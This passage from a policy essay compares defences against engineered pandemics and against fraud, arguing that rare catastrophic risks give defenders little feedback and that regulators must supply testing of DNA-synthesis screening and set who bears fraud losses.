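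Nobody can test a defence against engineered pandemics by counting how many occur. Suppose such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and a new defence halves it. The probability of 50 years without one would be about 61% without the defence and 78% with it. Fifty years without a pandemic would therefore be weak evidence that the defence had worked, and a single failure could kill millions of people.

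This difference affects every premise of the adaptation argument:

| Premise | Biology | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers appear gradually | Capabilities may, but the harm could come all at once | Losses mostly grow from year to year |
| Early harms are visible and survivable | Not reliably, so defenders need tests and demonstrations | Survivable for society, though many victims stay silent |
| Equal tools help defenders as much | For screening, yes; much less for making and distributing vaccines | For detecting suspicious payments, yes; less for protecting people's trust |
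| Institutions have the means and motive | Suppliers have little motive without a law | Strong for whoever has to pay for the losses |

Fraud fits the argument better, but the argument's last premise has a weakness. When a victim sends cryptocurrency to a criminal, the victim usually bears the whole loss, and the companies whose services the criminal used may lose nothing. Plenty of feedback is available, but the people who could act on it have less reason to. Victims, including the people over 60 who reported about 37% of all losses in 2025, can't redesign a payment system. A regulator can change these incentives by deciding who bears the losses.

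In biology, a regulator has to give defenders feedback on their defences as well as a motive to improve them. The research on screening software shows that this is possible, because a test exposed the failures and the software was repaired before any known attack. Regular tests of suppliers would provide the same feedback on the rest of the screening system. The November policy assigns those tests to NIST, but only "subject to the availability of funding".
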